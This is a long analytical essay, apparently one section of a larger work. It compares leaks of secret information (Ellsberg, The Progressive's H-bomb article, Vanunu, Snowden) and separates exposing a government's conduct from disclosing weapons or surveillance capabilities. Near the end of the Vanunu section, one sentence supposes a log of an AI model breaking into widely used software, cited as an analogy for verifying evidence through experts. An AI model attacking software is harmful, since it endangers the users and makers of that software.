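Later evidence favours the majority. Prados and his colleagues compared the government's secret list of dangerous items with the documents and the history of the war, and found the claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971". Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case without being allowed to see all the papers, said in 1989 that he had not seen a "trace of a threat to the national security" in what the newspapers published.

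### The case against Ellsberg

The newspapers and their source could still be prosecuted after the newspapers won in the Supreme Court. White wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. The government never charged the newspapers, but a grand jury in Los Angeles had indicted Ellsberg for theft and espionage before the Court ruled. A later indictment added charges and named Russo. By Ellsberg's count, he faced 115 years in prison. Unlike Theodore Hall, who kept quiet for decades, Ellsberg gave himself up and defended what he had done.

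The trial began in January 1973. In April, prosecutors disclosed that a secret White House unit, nicknamed the Plumbers because its job was to stop leaks, had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for his records. The FBI had also recorded Ellsberg on a wiretap and could no longer find the tapes or the logs. During the trial, John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, met the judge, Matthew Byrne, to discuss making him director of the FBI. Byrne dismissed all the charges on May 11, ruling that the "bizarre events have incurably infected the prosecution".

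No jury decided whether Ellsberg had committed a crime, and no court ruled on whether a leaker can use the public interest as a defense. Edward Snowden, who compared himself with Ellsberg, therefore had no precedent from that case to rely on when prosecutors charged him under the same Espionage Act in 2013.

### The nuclear papers

Ellsberg had also copied a second set of documents, which he considered more important. He had worked at RAND on nuclear command and war planning from 1959, and according to Undark, these documents included operational plans for general nuclear war that he had drafted. In 1961 he had seen the military's estimate of how many people American strikes would kill. Bunk puts it at about 600 million, not counting Americans killed in a counterattack. Ellsberg was shocked that the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, knew how many people would die.

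He released the Vietnam study first because that war was killing people every day, and he planned to release the nuclear papers after his trial. In an interview carried by Boise State Public Radio (2023), he said he gave the nuclear papers to his brother, who hid them in a compost heap. When the FBI started poking at the heap, his brother moved them to a rubbish dump, under an old iron stove. In the summer of 1971 Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump down the hillside, and nobody recovered the papers.

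Ellsberg told the story in *The Doomsday Machine* in 2017. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who had interviewed him at length, wrote on his blog Restricted Data that Ellsberg drew on extensive notes from the 1970s and had an exceptional memory. Wellerstein still wanted corroboration, which is hard to get because most of the people in the book are dead and many of the documents remain classified. Ellsberg said he had waited so long because publishers had little interest in nuclear weapons. Wellerstein was unconvinced, and suspected that Ellsberg, who had good reason to fear a second prosecution, had decided to put his family first.

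War plans mostly reveal conduct. They record what a government has decided to do and what it expects to happen, and the 600 million figure is strong evidence of both. An enemy who learns the targets, routes and timing can move the targets and strengthen defences along the routes, so publication can weaken a capability without transferring it. Other documents that war planners hold could transfer a capability. Leaking the codes that authenticate a launch order, for instance, would be a capability disclosure, because they might let an outsider forge an order.

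Nobody can now check what mixture the lost box held. Ellsberg could have made most of his case with the casualty estimate and the rules on who could order an attack, without publishing any targets. Wellerstein notes that Ellsberg eventually put several other nuclear documents on the website for his book, some without the official deletions, though they were much tamer than the ones he had meant to leak. Democracy Now! reports that in 2021 he also disclosed a classified study he had kept for decades, which covered American plans to attack China with nuclear weapons during the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis. The government did not charge him.

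### Effects on the war and on trust

Ellsberg wanted the leak to end the war, and the result disappointed him. He later told Democracy Now! that the war had "four more years to run" and that those years were much like the ones before. Air & Space Forces Magazine also found that the leak had little or no effect on the war's course. One reason is that the study stopped before Nixon took office. Ellsberg believed that Nixon was repeating the same deception, but he had too few documents to prove it, and he told Pressenza that he had "failed, in a sense". Another reason is that by 1970 most Americans already thought the war was a mistake, so the people most likely to believe the papers needed little persuading.

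Gelb doubted that even early disclosure would have prevented the war. He said that officials lied, but that they went into Vietnam mainly because they sincerely believed losing it would deliver the rest of Asia to communism, and that Ellsberg had believed this too. This seems right about 1961 but less convincing about 1964, when voters were choosing between two candidates without knowing how close their positions on bombing were.

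The leak also did diplomatic damage, though such damage is hard to measure. Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, argued on television that allies would talk less freely to American diplomats, and said that four or five governments had formally protested.

The effect on trust is easier to see, although the Vietnam War had already caused much of the damage. Kobrick concludes that the papers deepened the public's mistrust of the government, and of the presidency in particular. Nixon at first thought that the study mostly hurt the Democrats and that he should leave it alone, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, persuaded him to act. The White House then set up the Plumbers, two of whom went on to organise the burglary at the Watergate building. The cover-up of that burglary forced Nixon to resign in August 1974. Congress cut off money for American combat in Indochina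 in the summer of 1973, when the scandal had already weakened him. The leak may therefore have helped to keep American forces from returning to the war, though Ellsberg could not have planned for it to happen this way.

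## The Progressive and Mordechai Vanunu: technical detail used as evidence

Howard Morland and Mordechai Vanunu, unlike Daniel Ellsberg before them, thought they needed technical material to make their point. Morland, a freelance writer, worked out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1978, and *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, tried to publish it the next year as an argument against nuclear secrecy. In 1986 Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and production details to prove that Israel had far more nuclear weapons than outsiders believed. Vanunu had a much stronger case for needing the technical material he disclosed.

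### How Morland found the principle

Morland was a former Air Force pilot who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. He was lecturing to opponents of nuclear power, and he thought a model bomb he could open in front of an audience would make the weapon real to them. To build one, he had to know what went inside. The basic designs of atomic bombs were public by then, but the 1951 idea that made the far more powerful hydrogen bomb possible was still secret.

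Morland had no security clearance or science degree. Morland (2005) recalls reading encyclopedia articles, interviewing physicists and touring six of the seven factories that made bomb components, on a $500 travel allowance from the magazine. He drew several incorrect designs, and understood the principle only after a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos commented on one of the drawings. Because he was an outsider, "leak" is a poor word for what he did. Officials still suspected that sympathetic scientists at the weapons laboratories had helped outsiders, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a September 1979 press report.

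The editors wanted the work checked, so Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent the drawings to George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had for years challenged his students to discover the secret. Rathjens sent them on to Washington. In late February 1979, Day also gave the article to the Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, and asked it to confirm that the technical content was accurate. The department answered that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published, but the magazine refused.

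### Secret from the start

Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Congress removed that step for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept the rule when it rewrote the law in 1954. The resulting category, Restricted Data, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, information leaves the category only when the government decides that it can be published without "undue risk to the common defense and security".

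People call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who has a new idea about bombs on his own may not tell anyone about it. James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in March 1979 that it mattered whether somebody had stolen or leaked the information in the article. If nobody had, he wrote, the government was censoring material that was already public.

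Restricted Data is the American legal category closest to a definition of capability disclosure, but it is broader. It also covers plutonium production figures, which a critic might want to publish only to show how many bombs a government was making.

### Why the judge stopped the article

The government sued. Federal district judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, temporarily barred publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. Although he accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of very good scientists, he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by helping it avoid some approaches that don't work. Congressional staff had made the same argument about the information on separating uranium that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

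Eight years earlier, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers. Warren gave three reasons for deciding differently. The Pentagon Papers covered events that were three to twenty years old, and the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment. The third reason, which he thought most important, was that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe this would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

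Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would do serious damage to press freedom, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He was right to give weight to irreversible harm, but he gave no estimate of how likely each mistake was. Without one, a judge could use the same reasoning to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons.

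Warren also found that the harm would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", roughly the standard Justice Stewart had set in 1971. This finding is the weakest part of the opinion. Warren likened Morland's article to news of troop movements in wartime, but a country that obtained the article in 1979 would have needed years to use it.

Warren was more convincing about what the public needed. Morland and the editors wanted an informed debate about nuclear weapons, but he saw no plausible reason why citizens had to know the technical details of how the weapons were built to take part in that debate.

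Before issuing the injunction, Warren proposed that a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge try to settle the disputed deletions and report back in ten days. He was acting on a suggestion from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously rejected the proposal. Their principal lawyer told the court that they would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report on the ruling.

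### How the secret came out anyway

The order bound the magazine, but anyone else could try to repeat what Morland had done. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* soon ran its own article. Erwin Knoll, *The Progressive*'s editor, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that the court order did not even allow him to say whether the *Sentinel*'s article was accurate. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers.

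Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described his own version of the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and copies reached several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on Sunday, September 16, 1979. The next day the Justice Department dropped its case against *The Progressive*. The department's spokesman, quoted in The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), said Hansen had exposed the three critical concepts the government was trying to protect. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, adds that the government backed down when it looked as though it might lose.

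The appeals court dismissed the case in October without ruling on the merits, and *The Progressive* published the article unaltered in November. No higher court therefore decided in this case whether the government may treat a private person's ideas as born secret. The government still claims that power but has used it more gently. When Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, wrote a book about the bomb, the Department of Energy asked him for extensive changes but did not seek an injunction, as History News Network recounts.

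The lawsuit also helped Morland correct mistakes in his article. During the case he gathered corrections from press reports, an anonymous letter and the library document, and afterwards he found more in the edited court papers. He printed a full page of corrections a month after the article. The government had already said publicly, in sworn statements, that the original was accurate enough to be dangerous. This is a clear example of what Nick Bostrom called an attention hazard.

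### Whether the public needed the secret

Morland wanted to show people the bomb as an ordinary industrial product, and he and his editors hoped for a court case that would test the Atomic Energy Act. He also had a serious argument about democracy, writing that voters in the middle of the century had no idea what weapons their government was developing or what it was deciding about them.

The history supports his point. Before President Truman ordered a crash programme in 1950 to build the hydrogen bomb, officials knew that American cities, many of them clustered on the coasts, were more vulnerable to such a weapon than Soviet cities were. They also knew that making hydrogen bombs would slow the production of atomic bombs. Wellerstein found that neither fact reached the public debate. Both would have been useful to voters, but neither concerns how a hydrogen bomb works. A leaker could have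 supplied what the debate lacked almost entirely through conduct disclosures.

Herbert York, a former head of one of the weapons laboratories, had similarly attacked the secrecy around the decision in a 1976 book, while openly leaving out the one technical fact that was still secret. Morland felt the omission undermined York's argument. It's hard to see why, since readers could follow York's account of who decided what without the missing fact.

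Morland did use his diagram to match the bomb's components to the companies that made them, and he credits activists with driving all of those contractors out of the business within a few years. He also mentions the closure of the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. But protesters need to know which factory makes bomb parts, not how the parts interact, and Rocky Flats stopped production in 1989 after federal agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes. Many of Morland's allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought publication was rash. The reviewer in The Christian Science Monitor's *A bomb that backfired* feared that he had done "a monstrous disservice" to his own cause. Journalists were bored when Morland explained the secret at a press conference.

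The detail did bear on one claim, Knoll's main one, that secrecy was not protecting the country. An amateur's discovery of the secret is good evidence for that claim if someone confirms that he got it right, and the government confirmed it by suing. After March 1979 everyone knew that a man without a physics degree had come close enough to alarm three cabinet departments, so printing the article in November added little evidence.

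Publishing the principle doesn't seem to have done much harm either. According to Wellerstein, no new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. The principle is no use to a country without working atomic bombs.

### Two experts who disagreed about the danger

In 1979 the danger was harder to judge. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, had signed an affidavit supporting the government. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, thought Bethe had not seen all the relevant evidence and wrote to him. Both men had security clearances, so they could argue about the content itself. Their ten letters, some of them classified, became public only when Morland (2002) posted them in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*.

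Kidder's evidence was a handful of published articles, including reports of a talk by a Soviet physicist in 1976. He argued that any country able to build an atomic bomb could assemble a competent team, which would find these articles and could not fail to deduce the principle from them. Bethe thought the articles individually gave away very little. He worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not quite get the idea on their own, and he thought Morland would be serving it to them "on a platter". Kidder replied that a hydrogen bomb requires a series of test explosions, and that a government would worry more about the world's reaction to them than about any gap in its knowledge. Bethe agreed that a hydrogen bomb took a lot to build, but he still wanted to keep secrecy as the first line of defence.

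In an undated final note, Bethe told Kidder "you are right" about two of the published articles but not about why France had taken so long to build its hydrogen bomb. Kidder believes this conceded his main point, that the secret was already public. The note is only a few words long, and Bethe may have conceded less.

The two men largely agreed about the physics. They were guessing how able and determined some unknown foreign scientists would be, and having a security clearance did little to help them judge that. Warren had considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him on the danger, but decided it would only produce more opinions.

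### What Vanunu took out of Dimona

Experts had suspected for years that Israel had nuclear weapons, which it neither confirms nor denies. Vanunu worked at Dimona from 1976 to 1985, partly in a hidden underground plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel. On two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about sixty photographs there. He left Israel in January 1986 with the films and his notes and ended up in Australia, where Peter Hounam, a reporter for the *Sunday Times* of London, flew to meet him.

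Vanunu's most important disclosure was the number of weapons Israel had built. He said in an interview with CounterPunch (2004) that outsiders, including the CIA, had thought Israel had 10 or 15, and that nobody had known it was working on a hydrogen bomb. In another interview, reported by Cook (2004), he said he had not called for the destruction of Dimona but had wanted people to see what Israel had and judge for themselves. How many weapons a government has built is a matter of conduct, but Vanunu had never seen the whole arsenal and could support his number only with details of production, which made his a mixed disclosure.

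A bare assertion from Vanunu would have failed. As Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu*, the *Sunday Times* had recently embarrassed itself by publishing forged Hitler diaries. At the final editorial meeting, the paper's senior political columnist called Vanunu's story a probable hoax, even though the editors had the photographs. Vanunu had disappeared by then, and without technical evidence the editor would have had only the word of an unemployed technician on a subject about which the Israeli government refused to comment.

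### How the experts checked his account

The reporters questioned Vanunu for about four weeks and brought in Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory, to look for scientific flaws in his account. They also showed the photographs and a transcript to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. Barnaby found that Vanunu's figures for how much liquid passed through each stage of the plant fit together. A technician can report such figures without understanding the theory behind them, but somebody inventing a plant would find it hard to make them all consistent.

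The estimate of the arsenal rested on simple arithmetic. Vanunu's notes gave two ways to work out how much plutonium the plant made in a year. One could multiply the flow of liquid by the amount of plutonium in it and the time the plant ran, or count the finished pieces of metal. Dividing the result by the plutonium in one bomb gives the number of bombs a year. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) reported 40 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs, and a total of 100 to 200 weapons, ten times the earlier estimates. Taylor said there should "no longer be any doubt" that Israel was a nuclear weapons state.

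The number was probably too high. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, reexamined the notes and found that counting the finished pieces gives about 40 kilograms a year, while the normal flow of liquid gives only about 20, which is more consistent with the reactor's size. They suggest that Israel was also recasting plutonium from older weapons, so some of the pieces Vanunu counted were not new. Their figures add up to about 390 kilograms by the end of 1986, or nearly 80 weapons at five kilograms each. That is still several times what Vanunu said outsiders had assumed, so his main point still holds.

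### What a foreign state could have learned

Israel's enemies learned roughly how large its arsenal was, where the secret factory stood and how Israel had hidden it from satellites and inspectors. The information could have helped them plan an attack on the site or persuaded them not to start a war, but it did not enable them to make a bomb.

A government with its own weapons programme might have learned a little more from Vanunu's disclosures. His notes described how a working plutonium plant ran, and some of his photographs showed mock-ups of bomb components. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin combined the notes with published documents to work out how Israel had probably modified its reactor to raise output. Foreign specialists could have tried the same. But other countries had published the basic chemistry of plutonium extraction in the 1950s, and it was useless to anyone without a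 reactor.

Barnaby later played down the danger. Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004) describes a court declaration from that year in which he said that Vanunu had only an elementary grasp of the science and knew nothing that could still be of value to anyone. Barnaby was trying to get the restrictions on Vanunu lifted. In 1986 he had stressed how well Vanunu knew the techniques, but both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can know a procedure well without knowing why it works.

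### Abduction and prison

The weeks of checking made the story credible but left Vanunu waiting in London, where Israeli intelligence was already looking for him. He grew irritated with the delay and began taking walks alone. He met a woman in Leicester Square who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. They flew to Rome on September 30, 1986, according to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, whose agents seized him there and shipped him to Israel in chains. The *Sunday Times* published the story on October 5, while its journalists still did not know where he was.

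An Israeli court tried Vanunu in secret, convicted him in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, eleven of which he spent in solitary confinement. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction* reported his lawyer's arguments that he had disclosed nothing new and had only wanted to awaken a nuclear debate in Israel. The two arguments are in tension, because information that is already known seldom starts a debate.

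When Israel released Vanunu in 2004, it banned him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners. Israeli officials told the High Court that he still knew undisclosed secrets and wanted to reveal them. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, answered that hardly any physicist outside Israel would believe Vanunu was still a threat. The court upheld the restrictions in July. Israel jailed him again in 2007 for talking to foreigners, according to Index on Censorship's *A victim of Israel's atomic bluff* (2007).

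Gerald Steinberg, an Israeli political scientist, made the case against Vanunu in *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (2004), a paper for the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs. He argued that a whistleblower exposes corruption or lawbreaking, whereas Vanunu never claimed that Israel, which had not signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, had broken any law. In Steinberg's view, Vanunu was a technician who set his own opinion above a policy that elected governments had followed for decades and that most Israelis supported. Steinberg also says that the newspaper negotiated a substantial payment.

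The point about elected governments is strong, and it also applies to Theodore Hall. It is weaker here because voters had approved a policy without knowing its scale, and a hundred weapons may call for a different judgment than ten. But Israelis who thought ambiguity kept them safe could reasonably prefer not to be told. In practice, the ambiguity survived. In April 1988 a British minister declined to reassess Israel's nuclear capability in light of Vanunu's conviction, and still referred to Israel's "ambiguous position" (Hansard, 1988).

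### Publishing the proof or showing it to experts

People who make a surprising claim about a technology need evidence, and the best evidence may teach somebody how to use the technology. A publisher can avoid this by showing everything to trusted experts and printing only their conclusions. The *Sunday Times* showed everything to experts, but then printed a long, detailed text with photographs and a large drawing of the six underground floors. It could have printed the statements by Taylor and Barnaby, the estimated number of weapons and one or two pictures that revealed nothing sensitive, such as one of a control room. Most readers would have lost very little, since they could not have checked technical details such as flow rates.

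The main drawback of relying on experts is that they make mistakes. Readers in 1986 had to take the figure of 100 to 200 weapons on trust, and later scientists could correct it only because the notes and the full set of photographs had circulated beyond the newspaper. That is a good reason to show the evidence to a second group of specialists, but it doesn't require publishing all of it.

Experts are also better at judging whether material is genuine than how much harm it would do. Those who saw Vanunu's material agreed that it was genuine, but Bethe and Kidder disagreed about how much harm *The Progressive*'s article would do. The choice of expert matters too. Barnaby and Taylor no longer worked for a weapons laboratory and could speak openly, but other British scientists who backed Vanunu's account stayed anonymous because they still worked in the nuclear industry. Rathjens, whom *The Progressive*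 had trusted with its drawings, gave them to the government.

An employee of an AI company whose evidence is a log of a model breaking into widely used software could do the same. Two independent security researchers could repeat the attack in private and confirm publicly that it worked, and the software's maker could fix the flaw before anyone else saw the log.

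## Edward Snowden and the NSA surveillance programs, 2013

Edward Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In 2013 he gave journalists a secret court order proving that the American government was collecting records of its own citizens' phone calls in bulk. The order was a few pages of legal language that did not explain how to collect or search such records. The order and a leaked slide presentation about a program called PRISM come about as close as a leak about secret technology can to exposing only an institution's conduct. But Snowden also took a great many other documents, and the most serious criticism of him concerns those.

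### The phone records

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The order required part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA, every day, the details of all calls within the United States or between the United States and abroad. The government then admitted that it had been collecting such records in bulk since May 2006, including from other companies. The Second Circuit later reviewed the program and described how it worked in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

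The NSA received metadata, meaning the two phone numbers on a call, its time and its length, but not what anyone said. Metadata can still reveal private matters, such as a call to a suicide hotline. To search the records, an analyst started with a "seed", a phone number that the NSA had reason to link to a foreign terrorist group. The first "hop" found every number that had been in contact with the seed, the second found the contacts of those numbers, and a third found the contacts of the numbers from the second. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, three hops would reach up to a million numbers.

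The public knew none of this. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The text of Section 215 was public, but it appeared to let the government collect only records relevant to a particular investigation. The surveillance court's broader interpretation was secret, and many members of Congress had not heard of the program when they renewed the law in 2010 and 2011. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the program, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." After the leak he apologised and called his answer clearly erroneous.

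### PRISM

A day later, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* revealed PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtains emails, messages and files from American internet companies such as Google and Microsoft. An analyst chooses an identifier, for example the email address of a foreigner believed to be abroad, and the company must hand over that person's communications. The surveillance court approves the rules and the general categories of collection once a year, but not the individual targets. When a target writes to an American, the NSA gets the American's messages too.

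The legal basis for PRISM, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, had been public since 2008, so the program surprised lawyers less than the collection of phone records did. The leak revealed PRISM's name, its scale and the companies involved. It also led people to check what the government had told the courts. Government lawyers had assured the Supreme Court that prosecutors would notify defendants when evidence came from this kind of surveillance, but prosecutors did not begin doing so until the autumn of 2013.

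The first reports also contained an error. One slide referred to collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, and the *Post* reported that the NSA was tapping directly into those servers. The companies denied it, and the *Post* softened its story. Journalists can misread a genuine document, especially one written for colleagues who already knew the system.

### What the courts and Congress decided

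In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that monitors counterterrorism programs, found by three votes to two that the NSA's collection of phone records was illegal. The EFF (2014), a digital rights group that was suing over NSA surveillance, quoted the board's conclusion that the program "lacks a viable legal foundation". The board also found no investigation into a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. But in a second report that July, it judged that Section 702 surveillance, which includes PRISM, was lawful and valuable at its core.

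On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. The government had argued that all the records were relevant to counterterrorism because the NSA needed the whole collection to search it. The judges answered that by that reasoning any set of records would be relevant, including everyone's medical and financial files. They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the program by renewing the law, since Congress could not approve a program that many of its members did not know existed.

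The leaked order was useful in the lawsuit as well as in news coverage. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the new case, was a Verizon customer and could cite the order. An anonymous official's description of the program would have helped its case much less.

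The illegality wasn't obvious in advance. The surveillance court had renewed the program 41 times, and a trial judge dismissed the ACLU's lawsuit in 2013. Snowden exposed a secret interpretation of the law that judges later disagreed about. That is still a good reason for disclosure, because nobody outside the government could argue against the interpretation while it was secret.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records, and the government could request specific ones with a court order. The NSA abandoned this system in 2019.

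In September 2020, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in *United States v. Moalin* that the collection had violated the surveillance act and might have violated the Constitution. Officials defending the program in 2013 had cited the case, in which a jury convicted four Somali immigrants over $10,900 sent, or meant to be sent, to a terrorist group. The judges upheld the convictions because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. But after reading the classified file, they wrote that it did not support the impression officials had given of the program's importance.

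PRISM has survived. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the NSA could continue collecting because the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March. Congress is still debating whether the government should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. Publicity ended the program that had weak legal support and few results, and left the more useful one running under closer scrutiny. Someone who wanted the public to judge the programs would have little reason to object to that outcome, though Snowden's strongest supporters wanted more.

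### Who chose what to publish

Snowden gave journalists tens of thousands of documents, though he could have proved the existence of both programs with one court order and one slide presentation. According to Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026), in May 2013 he sent the filmmaker Laura Poitras and the *Post* writer Barton Gellman the keys to an encrypted archive of about 50,000 documents. In Hong Kong, where he fled that month, he gave the *Guardian* reporter Ewen MacAskill files from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Poitras filmed Snowden telling MacAskill, "You can make the decision on that, what's appropriate, what's not."

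The journalists decided what to publish, sometimes against Snowden's wishes. Gellman wrote that Snowden had asked the *Post* to promise to publish the entire PRISM presentation within 72 hours. The newspaper refused, asked officials what harm publication might do, and printed four of the 41 slides.

Asking officials for objections became normal, but editors were free to reject them. When The Intercept (2016), a news site that Poitras and the journalist Glenn Greenwald co-founded, released a batch of NSA documents, it heard the agency's comments and removed only the names of two fairly junior employees.

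Snowden had also taken about 160,000 communications that the NSA had intercepted, many of them private conversations between people not suspected of anything. The *Post* studied them and reported in 2014 that nine out of ten account holders were not the NSA's targets. It published this finding with a few excerpts. Printing the whole collection would have repeated the invasion of privacy that the article was about. But Snowden had already given strangers' private messages to reporters without asking the people involved.

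Daniel Ellsberg had made his most important choice himself when he kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers. A leaker who selects documents before handing them over limits the damage a careless or dishonest recipient can do, because the recipient never has the rest. But the leaker has to judge the danger alone, without hearing from officials who may know why a harmless-looking page matters.

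Selecting documents before leaking them also takes expertise and time. Ellsberg knew the study he leaked well, but Snowden was a computer administrator with access to material from many fields. Reading 50,000 documents at one a minute would take about five months of full-time work. Snowden told the *Guardian* that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed, which is hard to believe if he meant more than a quick look.

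Leaving the choice of what to publish to journalists made people's safety depend on how well the journalists guarded the files. In January 2014 the *New York Times* published a document in which an editor had incorrectly blacked out the name of an NSA employee and the target of an operation, so readers could uncover both. Libroot counts three copies of the files that Poitras gave to others as a precaution, including one to a person whose identity is still unknown. In July 2013, under pressure from the British government, *Guardian* executives destroyed the computers that held their London copy while GCHQ technicians watched. Other copies were already out of the government's reach.

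Snowden could have combined the two approaches by taking a few hundred documents on the surveillance of ordinary people and letting journalists choose among them. The reporters would have missed some stories they found in the larger archive, but far less unrelated material would have been at risk.

### The documents that had nothing to do with privacy

In September 2016 all 22 members of the House Intelligence Committee, Republicans and Democrats, endorsed a report severely critical of Snowden. In its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the committee wrote that he had removed about 1.5 million documents and that the vast majority concerned military, defense and intelligence programs with no bearing on individual privacy. It thought even Snowden probably did not know everything he had taken. In a summary of its findings, the committee added that a Defense Department review had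 identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which involved the department's own capabilities. It warned that if Russia or China had the documents, American troops would be in greater danger in a future war.

The strongest objection to what Snowden did is that he also took files on military capabilities. An insider who believes that the government is illegally collecting Americans' phone records has a reason to take documents about that collection, but not military files. If he takes whatever he can reach, other people bear the risk that he will lose control of it.

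The committee also found that the mass downloads began eight months before Clapper's testimony, which Snowden had called his breaking point. His first message to Greenwald, in December 2012, came before the testimony too. The testimony may have strengthened his resolve, but it can't have prompted him to start.

Gellman replied within days, in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He pointed out that senior officials could only guess at the number of documents. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, had said that the agency could count only what Snowden "touched, what he may have downloaded". Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argued that the figure includes files Snowden moved between computers as part of his job. The House Intelligence Committee itself called the number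 "estimated" in *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), when it released a censored version of the full report. Gellman, who acknowledged his own part in the disclosures, also found factual errors. For instance, the committee had written that Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen records giving the diploma's number and date.

Even if the 1.5 million figure is right, the public has seen almost none of the documents. *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026), a post on a blog about signals intelligence, counts 813 documents published with news stories, plus 2,142 issues of an internal NSA newsletter. Together these are about 0.2 percent of 1.5 million. No news outlet has published anything from the archive since May 2019. So the journalists left nearly all the military material unpublished.

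The gap doesn't show how much damage the unpublished documents did, because a foreign intelligence service could still have obtained them. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, and its 13 issues describe the greatest damage that was possible. The committee wrote that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow in June 2013, but the evidence is blacked out. Snowden says that he took no documents to Russia. The committee also quoted a Russian legislator who said that Snowden "did share intelligence", but the legislator seems to have been assuming that any security service would have got what it could. On the public evidence, Snowden took a very large risk with military secrets, and nobody outside the government can say whether it caused any harm.

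The committee argued that Snowden should have brought his concerns to it or another official overseer. But the committee already knew about the phone records program. The Second Circuit noted that the committee had not shared the government's briefing paper with the rest of the House before the 2011 vote to renew the law. Wyden also knew, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling the public. An official complaint might have been worth making for the record, but it probably would not have led to the public debate Snowden wanted.

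### Helping targets to avoid surveillance

Leaks about surveillance do harm mostly by making an agency's sources and methods less effective. The PRISM slides don't enable a reader to order Google to hand over someone's email, but a terrorist who reads them can stop using Google. The committee wrote that Snowden's disclosures had caused the United States to lose sources of intelligence "that had saved American lives", though the examples are blacked out.

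Gellman gave an example of a lost capability. In October 2013, he and the security researcher Ashkan Soltani reported that the NSA was secretly copying data as it moved between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. The companies encrypted users' connections to their services, but much of the traffic on their private cables was unencrypted, so anyone who tapped a cable could read it. After the story, Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and others encrypted the links between their data centers. Gellman granted that the NSA probably lost this access or found it harder to use, but he asked whether that should count as damage, since the agency could still legally demand the data from the companies.

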